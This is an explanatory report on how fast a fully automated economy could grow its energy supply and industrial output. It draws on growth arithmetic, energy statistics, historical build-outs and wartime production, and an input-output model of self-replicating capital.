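# How Fast AI Could Expand Energy Production and Industrial Output

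## What is being measured, and the arithmetic of growth

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid growth in physical output that would occur if automated factories could build more automated factories. In today's economy, the supply of workers limits such growth. A firm can build a second machine hall, but it can't manufacture the workers to staff it. Economies therefore put little of their output into expansion. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people consume about four-fifths of output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do the thinking that production needs, and robots the physical work, factories could produce their own workforce. Economies could then put more of their output into new capacity, and growth would compound.

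Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Full automation means that AI and robots can do all the cognitive and physical work needed for production. Capital means the machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure that producers use, including robots and computers in an automated economy.

"As fast as possible" needs a definition too, because published estimates leave out different obstacles. Here it means the fastest growth possible in a fully automated economy where money is ample and everyone involved wants speed. Only physics, engineering and law then slow the build-out. Physics limits how much energy and ore there is and how much heat the planet can shed. Engineering determines how many months or years pass between breaking ground and making the first product. Law includes permits, land rights and safety rules. The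 result is an upper range for growth, not a forecast. Binder's calculation comes close to this scenario but omits the law. He expects regulation to slow deployment, but doubts that every country would keep to a ban.

Binder's growth estimate does not depend on when full automation arrives, and he writes that no one knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. His more technical essay, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), adds that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen, which he considers a claim about technology rather than economics. Current statistics cannot settle how fast an automated economy would grow. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows 12 indicators, showed no decisive evidence of a transformation in July 2026, but we would expect that before full automation however fast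 the economy grew afterwards. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI will progress.

### Physical output and GDP

Economists usually measure growth by real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces for final use. Writers on the industrial explosion mostly count physical output instead, such as steel, electricity, machines and buildings. They do this because an industry whose product becomes nearly free can shrink to a negligible share of GDP even while its physical output grows rapidly. Binder expects goods to become exponentially cheaper when machines make everything, including more machines.

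The formula for real growth shows how this happens. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the growth of real consumption, on which real GDP rests, as

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the growth rate in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is the share of spending that goes to it. Suppose an industry doubles its output in a year, but its product has become so cheap that it takes only 2% of spending. It adds about two percentage points to measured growth. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, works through a starker case. An economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows 1% a year. People soon have about as much food as they care for, spending shifts to the quartets, and measured growth sinks from 5% towards 1%, although everyone has as much food as before and music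 besides. He concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, choose physical expansion for similar reasons. They point to cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy. American agriculture, by contrast, became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of GDP. Energy demand has also grown more slowly than GDP. Over the past 75 years, world energy demand rose sixfold (about two and a half doublings) while the economy grew 14-fold (nearly four doublings), according to the Energy Institute's annual *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*.

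Physical output also has a weakness as a measure, because there is no natural way to add a tonne of steel to a robot. If every industry grows at the same rate, as in the steady state that Binder calculates, any weighting of their products gives the same overall growth rate. The choice of weights matters in the first years of a changeover, when some industries would grow much faster than others. Physical output also doesn't measure welfare. An economy growing at its maximum rate would make mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and few things that people want for themselves. Binder defends the measure on the grounds that military power, human employment and material abundance all depend on how much gets built, whatever its price.

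### Energy, power and present totals

Energy is the closest thing industry has to a common unit, because every process uses it. Joules measure an amount of energy, and watts measure power, the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second. Statistics give the world's yearly energy supply in exajoules (EJ), each a billion billion joules. Dividing a year's supply in joules by the roughly 31.6 million seconds in a year gives the average power in watts.

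The world's energy supply is about 20 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts). The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts it at 655 exajoules (EJ) for 2025, an average of 20.8 TW. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses 633 EJ, or 20.1 TW, which is close to the IEA's total for 2023. The Energy Institute's total for 2025 is just over 600 EJ, or about 19 TW. The IEA and the Energy Institute both count roughly 520 EJ of coal, oil and gas, so nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from how they count other energy sources.

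These totals refer to primary energy, meaning energy as people first capture it, such as coal at the mine mouth, heat in a reactor or current from a solar panel. Power plants generated 32,132 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 on the IEA's count, an average of 3.67 TW. That is under a fifth of the primary figure, but the comparison understates the value of electricity because much primary energy is lost before it does useful work. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* reports that burning fossil fuels loses roughly two-thirds of their energy. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, Phil MacDonald of the think tank Ember gives the same fraction for energy supply as a whole, which would leave about 7 TW doing useful work.

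A forecast that "energy" will double is therefore ambiguous. According to MacDonald, an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of its petrol equivalent. An economy that replaced fuels with solar electricity could thus do much more work with the same amount of primary energy.

Power ratings also cause confusion, because engineers rate a solar panel by its output in strong sunlight, which it seldom reaches. At the end of 2025 the world's panels had a combined rating of about 2,800 gigawatts (GW, a thousandth of a terawatt), but they generated nearly 2,700 TWh over the year, an average of about 310 GW. A terawatt of new panels therefore adds roughly a tenth of a terawatt to average supply.

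### Growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity Q grows at a constant continuous rate g per year, its size after t years is

Q(t) = Q(0) × exp(gt)

A quantity growing at a continuous rate g per year doubles when exp(gt) equals 2, so its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.693/g years. The continuous rate is close to the ordinary yearly percentage when growth is slow, but well below it when growth is fast. An economy that doubles in a year has grown by 100% in ordinary terms, but its continuous rate is only 0.69 per year.

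According to Nachtrieb and Smith, world energy consumption grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, a rate that doubles consumption every 32 years. For electricity in more recent years, they give a rate of 2.89%, which doubles consumption every 24 years. The IEA reports that total energy growth slowed to 1.3% in 2025, while electricity grew by nearly 3%.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so energy supply would need about ten doublings to reach 1,000 times today's level, or about 21,000 TW. At the past growth rate of 2.14% a year, that would take about 320 years. At one doubling a year, roughly the pace that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, it would take ten years. Supply would be 32 times today's level after five years, and half of the final total would be added in the tenth year.

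The time needed to reach any target is ln(target ÷ start) ÷ g, and the logarithm makes the starting figure almost irrelevant. Starting from the Energy Institute's 600 EJ instead of the IEA's 655 EJ would delay reaching a fixed target by four years at the past growth rate, and by less than seven weeks at annual doubling. The growth rate, g, matters far more, because halving it doubles the wait. Disputes over how fast an automated economy could expand are therefore almost entirely about g and whether it stays constant.

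### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, hyperbolic when the doubling time shrinks, and logistic when growth slows towards a ceiling. Each shape goes with a different assumption about technology and resources.

If technology doesn't change, twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones, so the growth rate stays constant. Binder assumes this, so his curves are exponential. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish this "self-replicating" capital from capital that also improves itself by producing new knowledge, which speeds growth further. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that improvement makes growth accelerate because doubling the industrial base also doubles the number of AI systems at work, and if the larger number raises efficiency at all, output more than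 doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the acceleration in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to take between one and five doublings of the number of robots. It would take three if robots improved with experience as the economy as a whole has. They found no trustworthy data for robots themselves, so they based the range on other industries.

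Every quantity in the table below starts at 1, and those in the last three columns all double in the first year. In the hyperbolic case, the growth rate then doubles with every three doublings of output. In the logistic case, growth slows as output approaches an arbitrary ceiling of 1,000.

| Years | Past energy trend (2.14% a year) | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
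| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 8 | 18 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 16 | 187 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 32 | no finite value | 31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1,024 | no finite value | 506 |
| 15 | 1.38 | 32,768 | no finite value | 970 |

The hyperbolic curve passes 1,000 after about 4.4 years and goes to infinity before the end of the fifth year. No physical quantity can do that, so a hyperbola can describe a period of accelerating growth but not how it ends. One of the assumptions must fail before the curve reaches infinity. For example, construction time may reach a minimum, technology may stop improving, or energy may run short.

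The exponential and logistic columns are hard to tell apart for the first five years, so someone watching an automated economy through its early doublings could not infer the ceiling from the growth figures alone. Growth on Earth certainly has a ceiling. Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for the sunlight the planet intercepts is about 8,400 times present energy use, or thirteen doublings.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

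Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones that let the software watch a task and give advice in real time. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and a group of factories that make parts for one another's machines becomes able to reproduce the whole group. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do, and Davidson and Hadshar take fruit flies and rats as evidence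 that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

Forethought's note predicts that rapid industrial growth will start after rapid growth in AI's own abilities. Cognitive tasks, especially those in AI research, cover a narrower range than physical ones and avoid real-world frictions. They also leave plenty of records to train on, whereas data about physical work is expensive to gather. Forethought expects industrial growth to be slower as well. By its estimates, the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. The industrial feedback loop is also longer. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but a new factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

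Binder thinks a long gap in skill between the two is less likely. He argues that a system able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, already has the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they lacked a capable system to control them. If he is right, the delay between AGI and full automation is mostly the time it takes to manufacture the robots. Davidson and Hadshar think producing millions of humanoid robots would still take years, even with a perfected design.

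## How fast energy systems and industries have grown before

Young energy industries have grown faster than the large energy systems they belong to. China's solar capacity doubled about every two years over the past decade. The table below compares the world energy and electricity growth rates from Nachtrieb and Smith with some of the fastest sustained growth in individual countries. The figures for world solar generation come from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), and the national rates come from rounded official statistics. All growth rates are continuous.

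| System | Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Average power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy | 1964–2024 | 2.1% | 32 years | about 20,000 GW |
| World electricity | recent years | 2.9% | 24 years | 3,670 GW |
| US electricity | 1902–1929 | 11% | 6.3 years | 13 GW |
| US electricity | 1950–1973 | 7.5% | 9.3 years | 210 GW |
| Chinese electricity | 2000–2024 | 8.4% | 8.3 years | 1,150 GW |
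| French nuclear power | 1974–1990 | 19% | 3.6 years | 34 GW |
| World solar generation | 2015–2025 | 24% | 2.9 years | 317 GW |
| Chinese solar capacity | 2015–2024 | 34% | 2.1 years | about 100 GW |

Annual electricity generation in the United States rose from about 6 TWh in 1902 to 117 TWh in 1929 as factories and homes adopted electric motors and lighting. It rose from about 330 TWh in 1950 to 1,860 TWh in 1973. By then nearly every building was connected, so growth had to come from customers using more electricity.

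China's growth is the most relevant precedent for an industrial explosion, because its electricity system was already big when the boom began. Generation rose from about 1,360 TWh in 2000 to 4,210 TWh in 2010, a doubling time of just over six years. No other system of that size has grown as fast. Growth then slowed, and generation reached about 10,090 TWh in 2024, a doubling time of 11 years since 2010.

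France shows how fast a government can replace one energy source with another. After the oil shock of 1973, Pierre Messmer's government committed the country to nuclear power, and the state utility ordered reactors in batches of a standard design. Nuclear output rose from about 14 TWh in 1974 to about 300 TWh in 1990. France's total electricity supply grew far more slowly, since much of the new output replaced oil and coal.

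### Electricity in 2025 and 2026

World electricity generation rose by over 850 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. Solar provided about 600 TWh of that increase by the IEA's count and 636 TWh by Ember's. Coal generation fell by around 0.5%, and gas rose by about the same percentage. Nuclear output reached a record but grew by only 1.2%, a pace that would double it in 58 years. The IEA attributes the nuclear increase to restarted reactors in Japan, strong performance by French plants and new units in several countries.

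Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026) reports that in July the IEA forecast electricity demand growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, up from 3% in 2025. If demand kept growing at the forecast pace, it would double in about 19 years instead of 24. That would be a marked change for such a large system, but still about half the rate of the American postwar boom.

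Solar is growing much faster. Ember reports that panels generated 256 TWh in 2015, 1,333 TWh in 2022 and 2,778 TWh in 2025. The 30% rise in 2025 was the largest percentage increase in eight years. But solar supplied only a little over 1% of the world's primary energy in 2024, so 30% growth raised the total by only about a third of a percent. Solar was still the largest single contributor to growth in world energy supply in 2025, accounting for more than a quarter of the increase, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

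Batteries are growing faster still. Ember estimates the world installed 250 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of battery storage in 2025, 46% more than in 2024. At that pace, yearly installations would double in 22 months. Battery costs fell 20% in 2024 and a further 45% in 2025. The batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar generation from midday to other hours. In Chile and Australia, the share was over 50%.

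### Solar additions have stopped accelerating

For total solar capacity to keep doubling every three years, yearly additions must also double every three years, which requires them to grow by about 26% a year. In 2025 they grew by only 11%, from 582 GW to 647 GW, according to Ember figures reported in Grengy Solar's *Solar Leads Global Additions in 2025 As Wind Growth Accelerates* (2026).

Solar additions are falling in 2026. The IEA expects 547 GW, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025 and the first decline in over a decade, according to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, an article on the Norwegian news site Energi og Klima. The research company BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from its August forecast of 649 GW. The trade association SolarPower Europe had earlier predicted a smaller fall, from 664 GW to about 612 GW, as reported in TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit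 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*. These organisations count differently, and their totals for 2025 range from 634 to 664 GW. The IEA's own figure for 2025 was 605 GW in April, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Each 2026 forecast is therefore comparable only with the same organisation's figure for 2025, but all three organisations forecast a decline.

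Most of the drop is in China, where BloombergNEF expects additions to fall from 383 GW to 243 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). In June 2025, China stopped guaranteeing fixed payments to new solar plants and made developers compete in auctions. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026), citing the IEA's latest renewables outlook, reports that additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year before. Several other large markets are also close to saturation at midday. Øvrebø writes that grid operators there must switch off solar plants for more hours to avoid overloading the network, and that solar electricity earns less.

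Solar generation is still rising quickly despite the fall in additions. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts another increase of around 600 TWh in 2026, which would match the record set in 2025, partly because panels installed during 2025 ran for only part of that year but will run for all of 2026. Because the base is now larger, the same increase would amount to growth of about 21%, down from 30% in 2025.

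Both the IEA and BloombergNEF expect annual solar additions to start recovering in 2027, but slowly. The IEA forecasts 632 GW for 2030 and BloombergNEF forecasts 658 GW, both close to the 2025 level. If additions rise steadily from 547 GW to 632 GW, the world's solar capacity will roughly double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. Its doubling time would then be about five years, up from about three.

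This slowdown is poor evidence of how fast the world could build solar power if speed were the priority. Developers cut their orders because midday electricity had become less profitable, and Kizhakedath describes financial pressure on Chinese equipment makers, which would be surprising if panels were in short supply. The slowdown does show that expanding solar power takes more than making panels. It also requires storing the electricity, moving it to where people need it, or building factories that can run when the sun shines.

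### Peak growth as a share of national electricity

Percentage growth makes small industries look impressive. If a country goes from one wind farm to two, its wind industry has grown 100%, but its energy supply hasn't changed much. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* by measuring growth against a country's whole electricity supply.

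They started from the idea that a new energy technology follows an S-curve in each country. As the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* explains, growth is slow and erratic at first, then accelerates almost exponentially, reaches a maximum, and finally slows as the market fills. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

Q(t) = L ÷ (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Q is the technology's yearly output, L is the ceiling it approaches, and k is its growth rate in the early, nearly exponential phase. The curve is steepest at the inflection point, t₀, when output is half the ceiling, and its slope there is kL/4. Dividing that slope by the country's total electricity supply gives peak growth as a percentage of supply per year.

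Suppose a country uses 500 TWh of electricity a year and its solar output follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 TWh a year and an early growth rate of 0.3 per year. Solar output grows fastest when it reaches 30 TWh a year. At that point it rises by 0.3 × 60 ÷ 4 = 4.5 TWh a year, which is 0.9% of the country's electricity supply. Relative to solar's own output, the growth rate is 15% a year, half the early rate.

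Cherp and colleagues fitted growth curves to wind and solar output in each of 60 countries (Nanowerk, 2021) and identified those where growth had stopped accelerating. Growth typically peaked at 0.8% of electricity supply per year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar, with the middle half of countries peaking between 0.6% and 1.1% for wind and between 0.4% and 0.9% for solar. They also found that countries that adopted the technologies later went through the early stages faster but did not reach higher peak growth rates. This is evidence against the idea that latecomers can build faster by learning from the pioneers.

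*Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* (2021) describes a study that tested climate scenarios. In half of the scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 °C, solar grows worldwide by more than 1.4% of electricity supply a year, and in a quarter it grows by more than 3.3%. Onshore wind grows by more than 1.3% of supply a year in half of them. Aleh Cherp pointed out that Germany was the only larger country to have sustained onshore wind growth comparable with the median scenario.

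Solar growth has since exceeded the range that the study found. The 636 TWh added in 2025 equalled about 2% of the world's electricity generation, more than three times the typical national peak in the 2021 study. China accounted for about 55% of the IEA's figure of 600 TWh, or roughly 330 TWh. That was about 3% of the country's own generation, which is a little over 10,000 TWh. A peak in a fitted curve therefore describes growth under the prices and policies of the time. If panels become much cheaper, a country that seemed to have passed its inflection point can start accelerating again.

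The same reasoning applies to the pause of 2026. Output rises by a constant amount each year near the inflection point of an S-curve, but it can also do so during a temporary lull. If solar output kept rising by 636 TWh a year, it would take another 46 years to match all the electricity the world generated in 2025. If it went back to doubling every three years, it would take about ten and a half years.

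The case for expecting growth to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve is weaker for solar and wind than for a finite resource such as oil. Hansen (2017), in *Limits to growth*, notes that analysts have applied logistic curves to oil and other fuels for more than 60 years. Extraction of a finite resource must slow as the resource runs out. Sunlight and wind don't run out, so a logistic curve for them depends on obstacles that slow installation and eventually stop it from growing. One such obstacle is the glut of midday power, which cheap storage would reduce, raising the ceiling of the curve.

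French nuclear power grew far faster than wind or solar on a rough version of this measure. Output rose from about 60 TWh in 1980 to about 215 TWh in 1985, an average of 31 TWh a year, when total national generation was some 330 TWh. That annual increase is more than 9% of national supply, over ten times the typical peak for onshore wind. France did this with large plants that take years to build, so long construction times do not prevent rapid growth when a country builds dozens of plants at once. But France is a single case with the unusual advantages of a state-owned utility, a standard design and a committed government. It also had plenty of oil and coal generation to displace.

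### Wars and other demand shocks

Most of these energy systems grew in ordinary markets or under peacetime policies. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collected cases in which a war forced producers to expand, with money suddenly plentiful and speed the priority. The study was written for Epoch AI to estimate how quickly companies could make robots if robots became very useful. For each product, it compared the yearly multiplier (one year's production divided by the previous year's) before and after the shock.

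The first three columns below give their figures. The other two follow by arithmetic.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
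| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This factor compares the yearly growth multipliers before and after the shock. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and 2.8 ÷ 1.25 is about 2.2. The continuous growth rate rose much more, from 0.22 to 1.03 per year. The doubling time therefore fell by much more than a factor of 2.2, from about three years to eight months.

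Fighter planes, tanks and artillery shells account for the whole range. Synthetic rubber is far above it because the United States imported natural rubber before the war and its synthetic production was flat at a very low level, so the first large plants multiplied output many times over. Building the industry still took four years. Drones fall below the range, but their row is hard to interpret. Denain and Rivière also describe how production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, grew from a craft-workshop scale to more than 2 million a year. Growth of 32% a year could not have produced that increase quickly, so the multiplier probably applies to a larger and more established drone market.

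Applying the factors to robots gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types such as industrial arms. A weakness of this method is that how much an industry speeds up depends partly on how slowly it was growing before, and it may have been growing slowly because nobody wanted more of its product. American and European shell makers, for example, were not expanding before 2022, because their governments were not ordering more shells. The multiplier after the shock is better evidence of what factories can do. In these six cases it ranges from 1.3 to 4.65, and most of the doubling times are between 5 and 16 months.

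Denain and Rivière are unsure whether robot production could grow faster or slower than production did in their historical cases. Demand for machines that could replace much of the world's manual labour might be far greater than demand for shells or tanks, and companies would have stronger reasons to remove every obstacle to production. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. American car factories switched to military vehicles, so much of the growth in tanks and aircraft came from existing buildings, machines and workers.

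Wartime electricity supply shows how much that switch mattered. American power plants generated about 180 TWh in 1940 and about 280 TWh in 1944, which is growth of 11% a year, while fighter production nearly tripled each year over much the same period. The government could convert car plants to make aircraft, but it had few industries it could convert into power stations. Applying Epoch AI's factors to a whole electricity system would give absurd results. World generation grows about 1.03-fold a year, and multiplying that by 2.2 would imply a doubling time of ten months, about a seventh of the shortest that the United States or China has achieved.

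### Why size matters, and what labour has to do with it

A small industry can double quickly because it draws on a much larger economy. Solar manufacturers buy glass, aluminium and machine tools from suppliers that mostly serve other customers, and they hire workers from other jobs. An industry that makes up a thousandth of the economy can double nearly ten times before it is as large as today's whole economy. Solar power has less room to grow within electricity, because it already provides close to 9% of the world's supply and would match all present generation after three and a half more doublings.

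The wartime doubling times of five to 16 months show that engineers can set up production lines for complicated goods that fast when existing industries supply the materials, machinery and people. An entire economy has no other industries to draw on. To double, it must make twice as much of nearly everything, including the machines that make machines, so the wartime figures aren't direct evidence that a whole economy could double in a year.

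The slow growth of large systems is equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year largely because that is how much more energy people wanted at the going price. Utilities build power stations to meet expected demand, and they stop when they have enough. Large systems can grow much faster when demand is strong, as China's did. China also invested about two-fifths of its output, and tens of millions of its people moved from farms into factories and construction. An automated economy would take both the investment and the growth in industrial labor further. Even in its best decade, China's electricity supply took six years to double, about six times as long as the doubling time of roughly one year that Binder calculates for full automation.

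Human workers built everything in both tables. Denain and Rivière's estimates also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots. The historical rates are therefore a reasonable guide to the first years of an industrial explosion, when people would still do most of the physical work. Production of individual goods that existing factories can switch to making, such as robots, might double in well under a year and a half. Electricity and total industrial output would probably grow much more slowly at first, and China's six-year doubling is the best precedent for a large system.

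The comparison with China stops holding later on, because China could move workers off its farms only once, whereas automated factories could keep adding robots. An automated economy should therefore grow faster than China did, but more slowly than individual products have, because all its industries would need to expand together. Past growth rates can't show where in that range it would settle. That depends on how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to produce more of them, and on how long each new plant takes to build.

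## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Today capital grows only about as fast as the workforce and its productivity, because investors stop adding machines once there is no one to run them. Robots that could run the machines would remove this limit. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. The new growth rate would depend on how much capital it takes to make more capital, including the capital used by suppliers and by their suppliers in turn.

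### An economy with two industries

Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines. Robots do all the work and, for now, cost nothing. All the numbers are invented.

| | Steel (per tonne) | Machines (per machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0.2 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| Machines needed to make one a year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of those machines that wears out each year | 10% | 10% |

The first row is a miniature input-output table. Real ones are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The second row gives the capital each industry needs. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year.

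Suppose the economy has 1,000 machines, half in steelworks and half in machine shops. The steelworks make 5,000 tonnes of steel a year, use 1,000 themselves and send 4,000 to the shops, which is exactly enough for the 1,000 new machines the shops can make. A hundred of those replace worn-out machines and 900 add to the stock, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 per year and doubles every nine months. It can keep growing at this rate as long as the new machines are split equally between the two industries.

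The economy grows more slowly if the machines are divided differently between steelworks and shops. With 800 machines in steelworks and only 200 in shops, the shops make 400 machines a year while unused steel piles up. After replacements, the stock of machines grows at 0.3 per year. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, and in this example it is 0.9 per year.

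Now suppose each machine needs a robot to run it, and that a robot takes a tenth as much effort to make as a machine and wears out as fast. The robots for 1,000 machines take as much effort to make as another 100 machines, but yearly output is still worth only 1,000 machines. Growth falls to 1,000 ÷ 1,100 − 0.1, or 0.81 per year. If a robot takes as much effort to make as a machine, growth falls to 0.4. If it takes ten times as much, output no longer covers wear and the economy shrinks. Replacing labour therefore slows growth only slightly when robots take much less effort to make than the machines they run, but substantially otherwise.

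### The general equation

The bookkeeping is the same for hundreds of industries. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from the fact that every product must go somewhere:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c + e

- x lists the yearly output of each industry.
- A holds the input-output table. Its entry for steel and cars, for example, is the value of the steel that goes into each dollar's worth of cars.
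- D gives the products that each industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital, per dollar of output.
- B gives the capital that each industry must hold, per dollar of yearly output. Multiplying it by dx/dt, the speed at which output rises, gives the new capital that expansion requires.
- c is household consumption and e is exports.

To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets c and e to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate g. Output is then x = v exp(gt), where v lists the relative sizes of the industries, and the equation becomes

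(I − A − D)v = gBv

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The left side is the amount of each product left after current production and replacements, and the right side is the amount that growth at rate g uses. In the example, v is five tonnes of steel for every machine. The equation for steel is 5 = 0.2 × 5 + 4, and the equation for machines is 1 = 0.1 + g × (0.1 × 5 + 0.5), so g is 0.9.

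Rearranging the equation shows why there is only one answer:

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bv = (1/g)v

Each column of the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B gives the output needed from all industries to equip one industry for another dollar of yearly output. None of the entries is negative, and for matrices of this kind, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a single mix of industries, all of positive size, that can all grow at the same rate without shortages or surpluses. An economy that starts with a different mix should move towards this one. According to the turnpike theorem, an economy following any long-term plan for the fastest growth will grow at the von Neumann rate most of the time, regardless of how it started.

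### What American data give

Binder fills in the matrices with US government figures for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 sectors. He uses separate accounts for the equipment and buildings that private industry owns, then adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities that firms depend on, for a total of about $34 trillion. He assumes that technology stays the same, apart from whatever it takes to automate labour.

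The result depends on how many hours the equipment runs. If a mill runs twice as long, it makes twice as much steel with the same capital, so its entries in B halve. It still needs the same ore and electricity per tonne, so A doesn't change. Binder compares four levels of use. Emergency utilization means running all plants around the clock except for realistic downtime, as in wartime.

| Use of equipment | Free labour | Central labour costs | Ten times those costs | Doubling time at central costs |
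|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
| Emergency utilization | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 11 months |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 7 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool. The rates leave out construction delays, worsening ores and consumption, all of which slow growth. They also rest on the assumption that capital wears out at the same yearly rate however heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would drop by about 0.025 at emergency utilization and 0.09 in the last row.

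The central costs assume a $30,000 robot body that works nearly nonstop and replaces about four full-time workers. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. Binder bases the AI's computing needs on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a million billion operations per second would plausibly match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of about 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs about $425,000, or some $3,300 per worker.

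Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the body prices in the ten-times column are close to today's. The computing cost is much less certain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and a tenfold increase doesn't cover its upper end. Binder argues that high costs would not last, because the price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. He expects an AGI that cost as much as human wages when it arrived to cost a fraction of that within a year. His argument is reasonable, but it relies on technical progress that the frozen-technology calculation otherwise excludes.

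The table shows how each sector's share of total output would change if the economy grew at its maximum rate, assuming the central labour costs.

| Sector | Share today | Share at maximum growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1-fold |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16-fold |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11-fold |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4-fold |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8-fold |
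| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4-fold |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

Robots and data centres together take up less than 2% of output, so including their cost lowers estimated growth only slightly. Binder warns against taking the dollar shares literally, since relative prices would shift as the economy changed.

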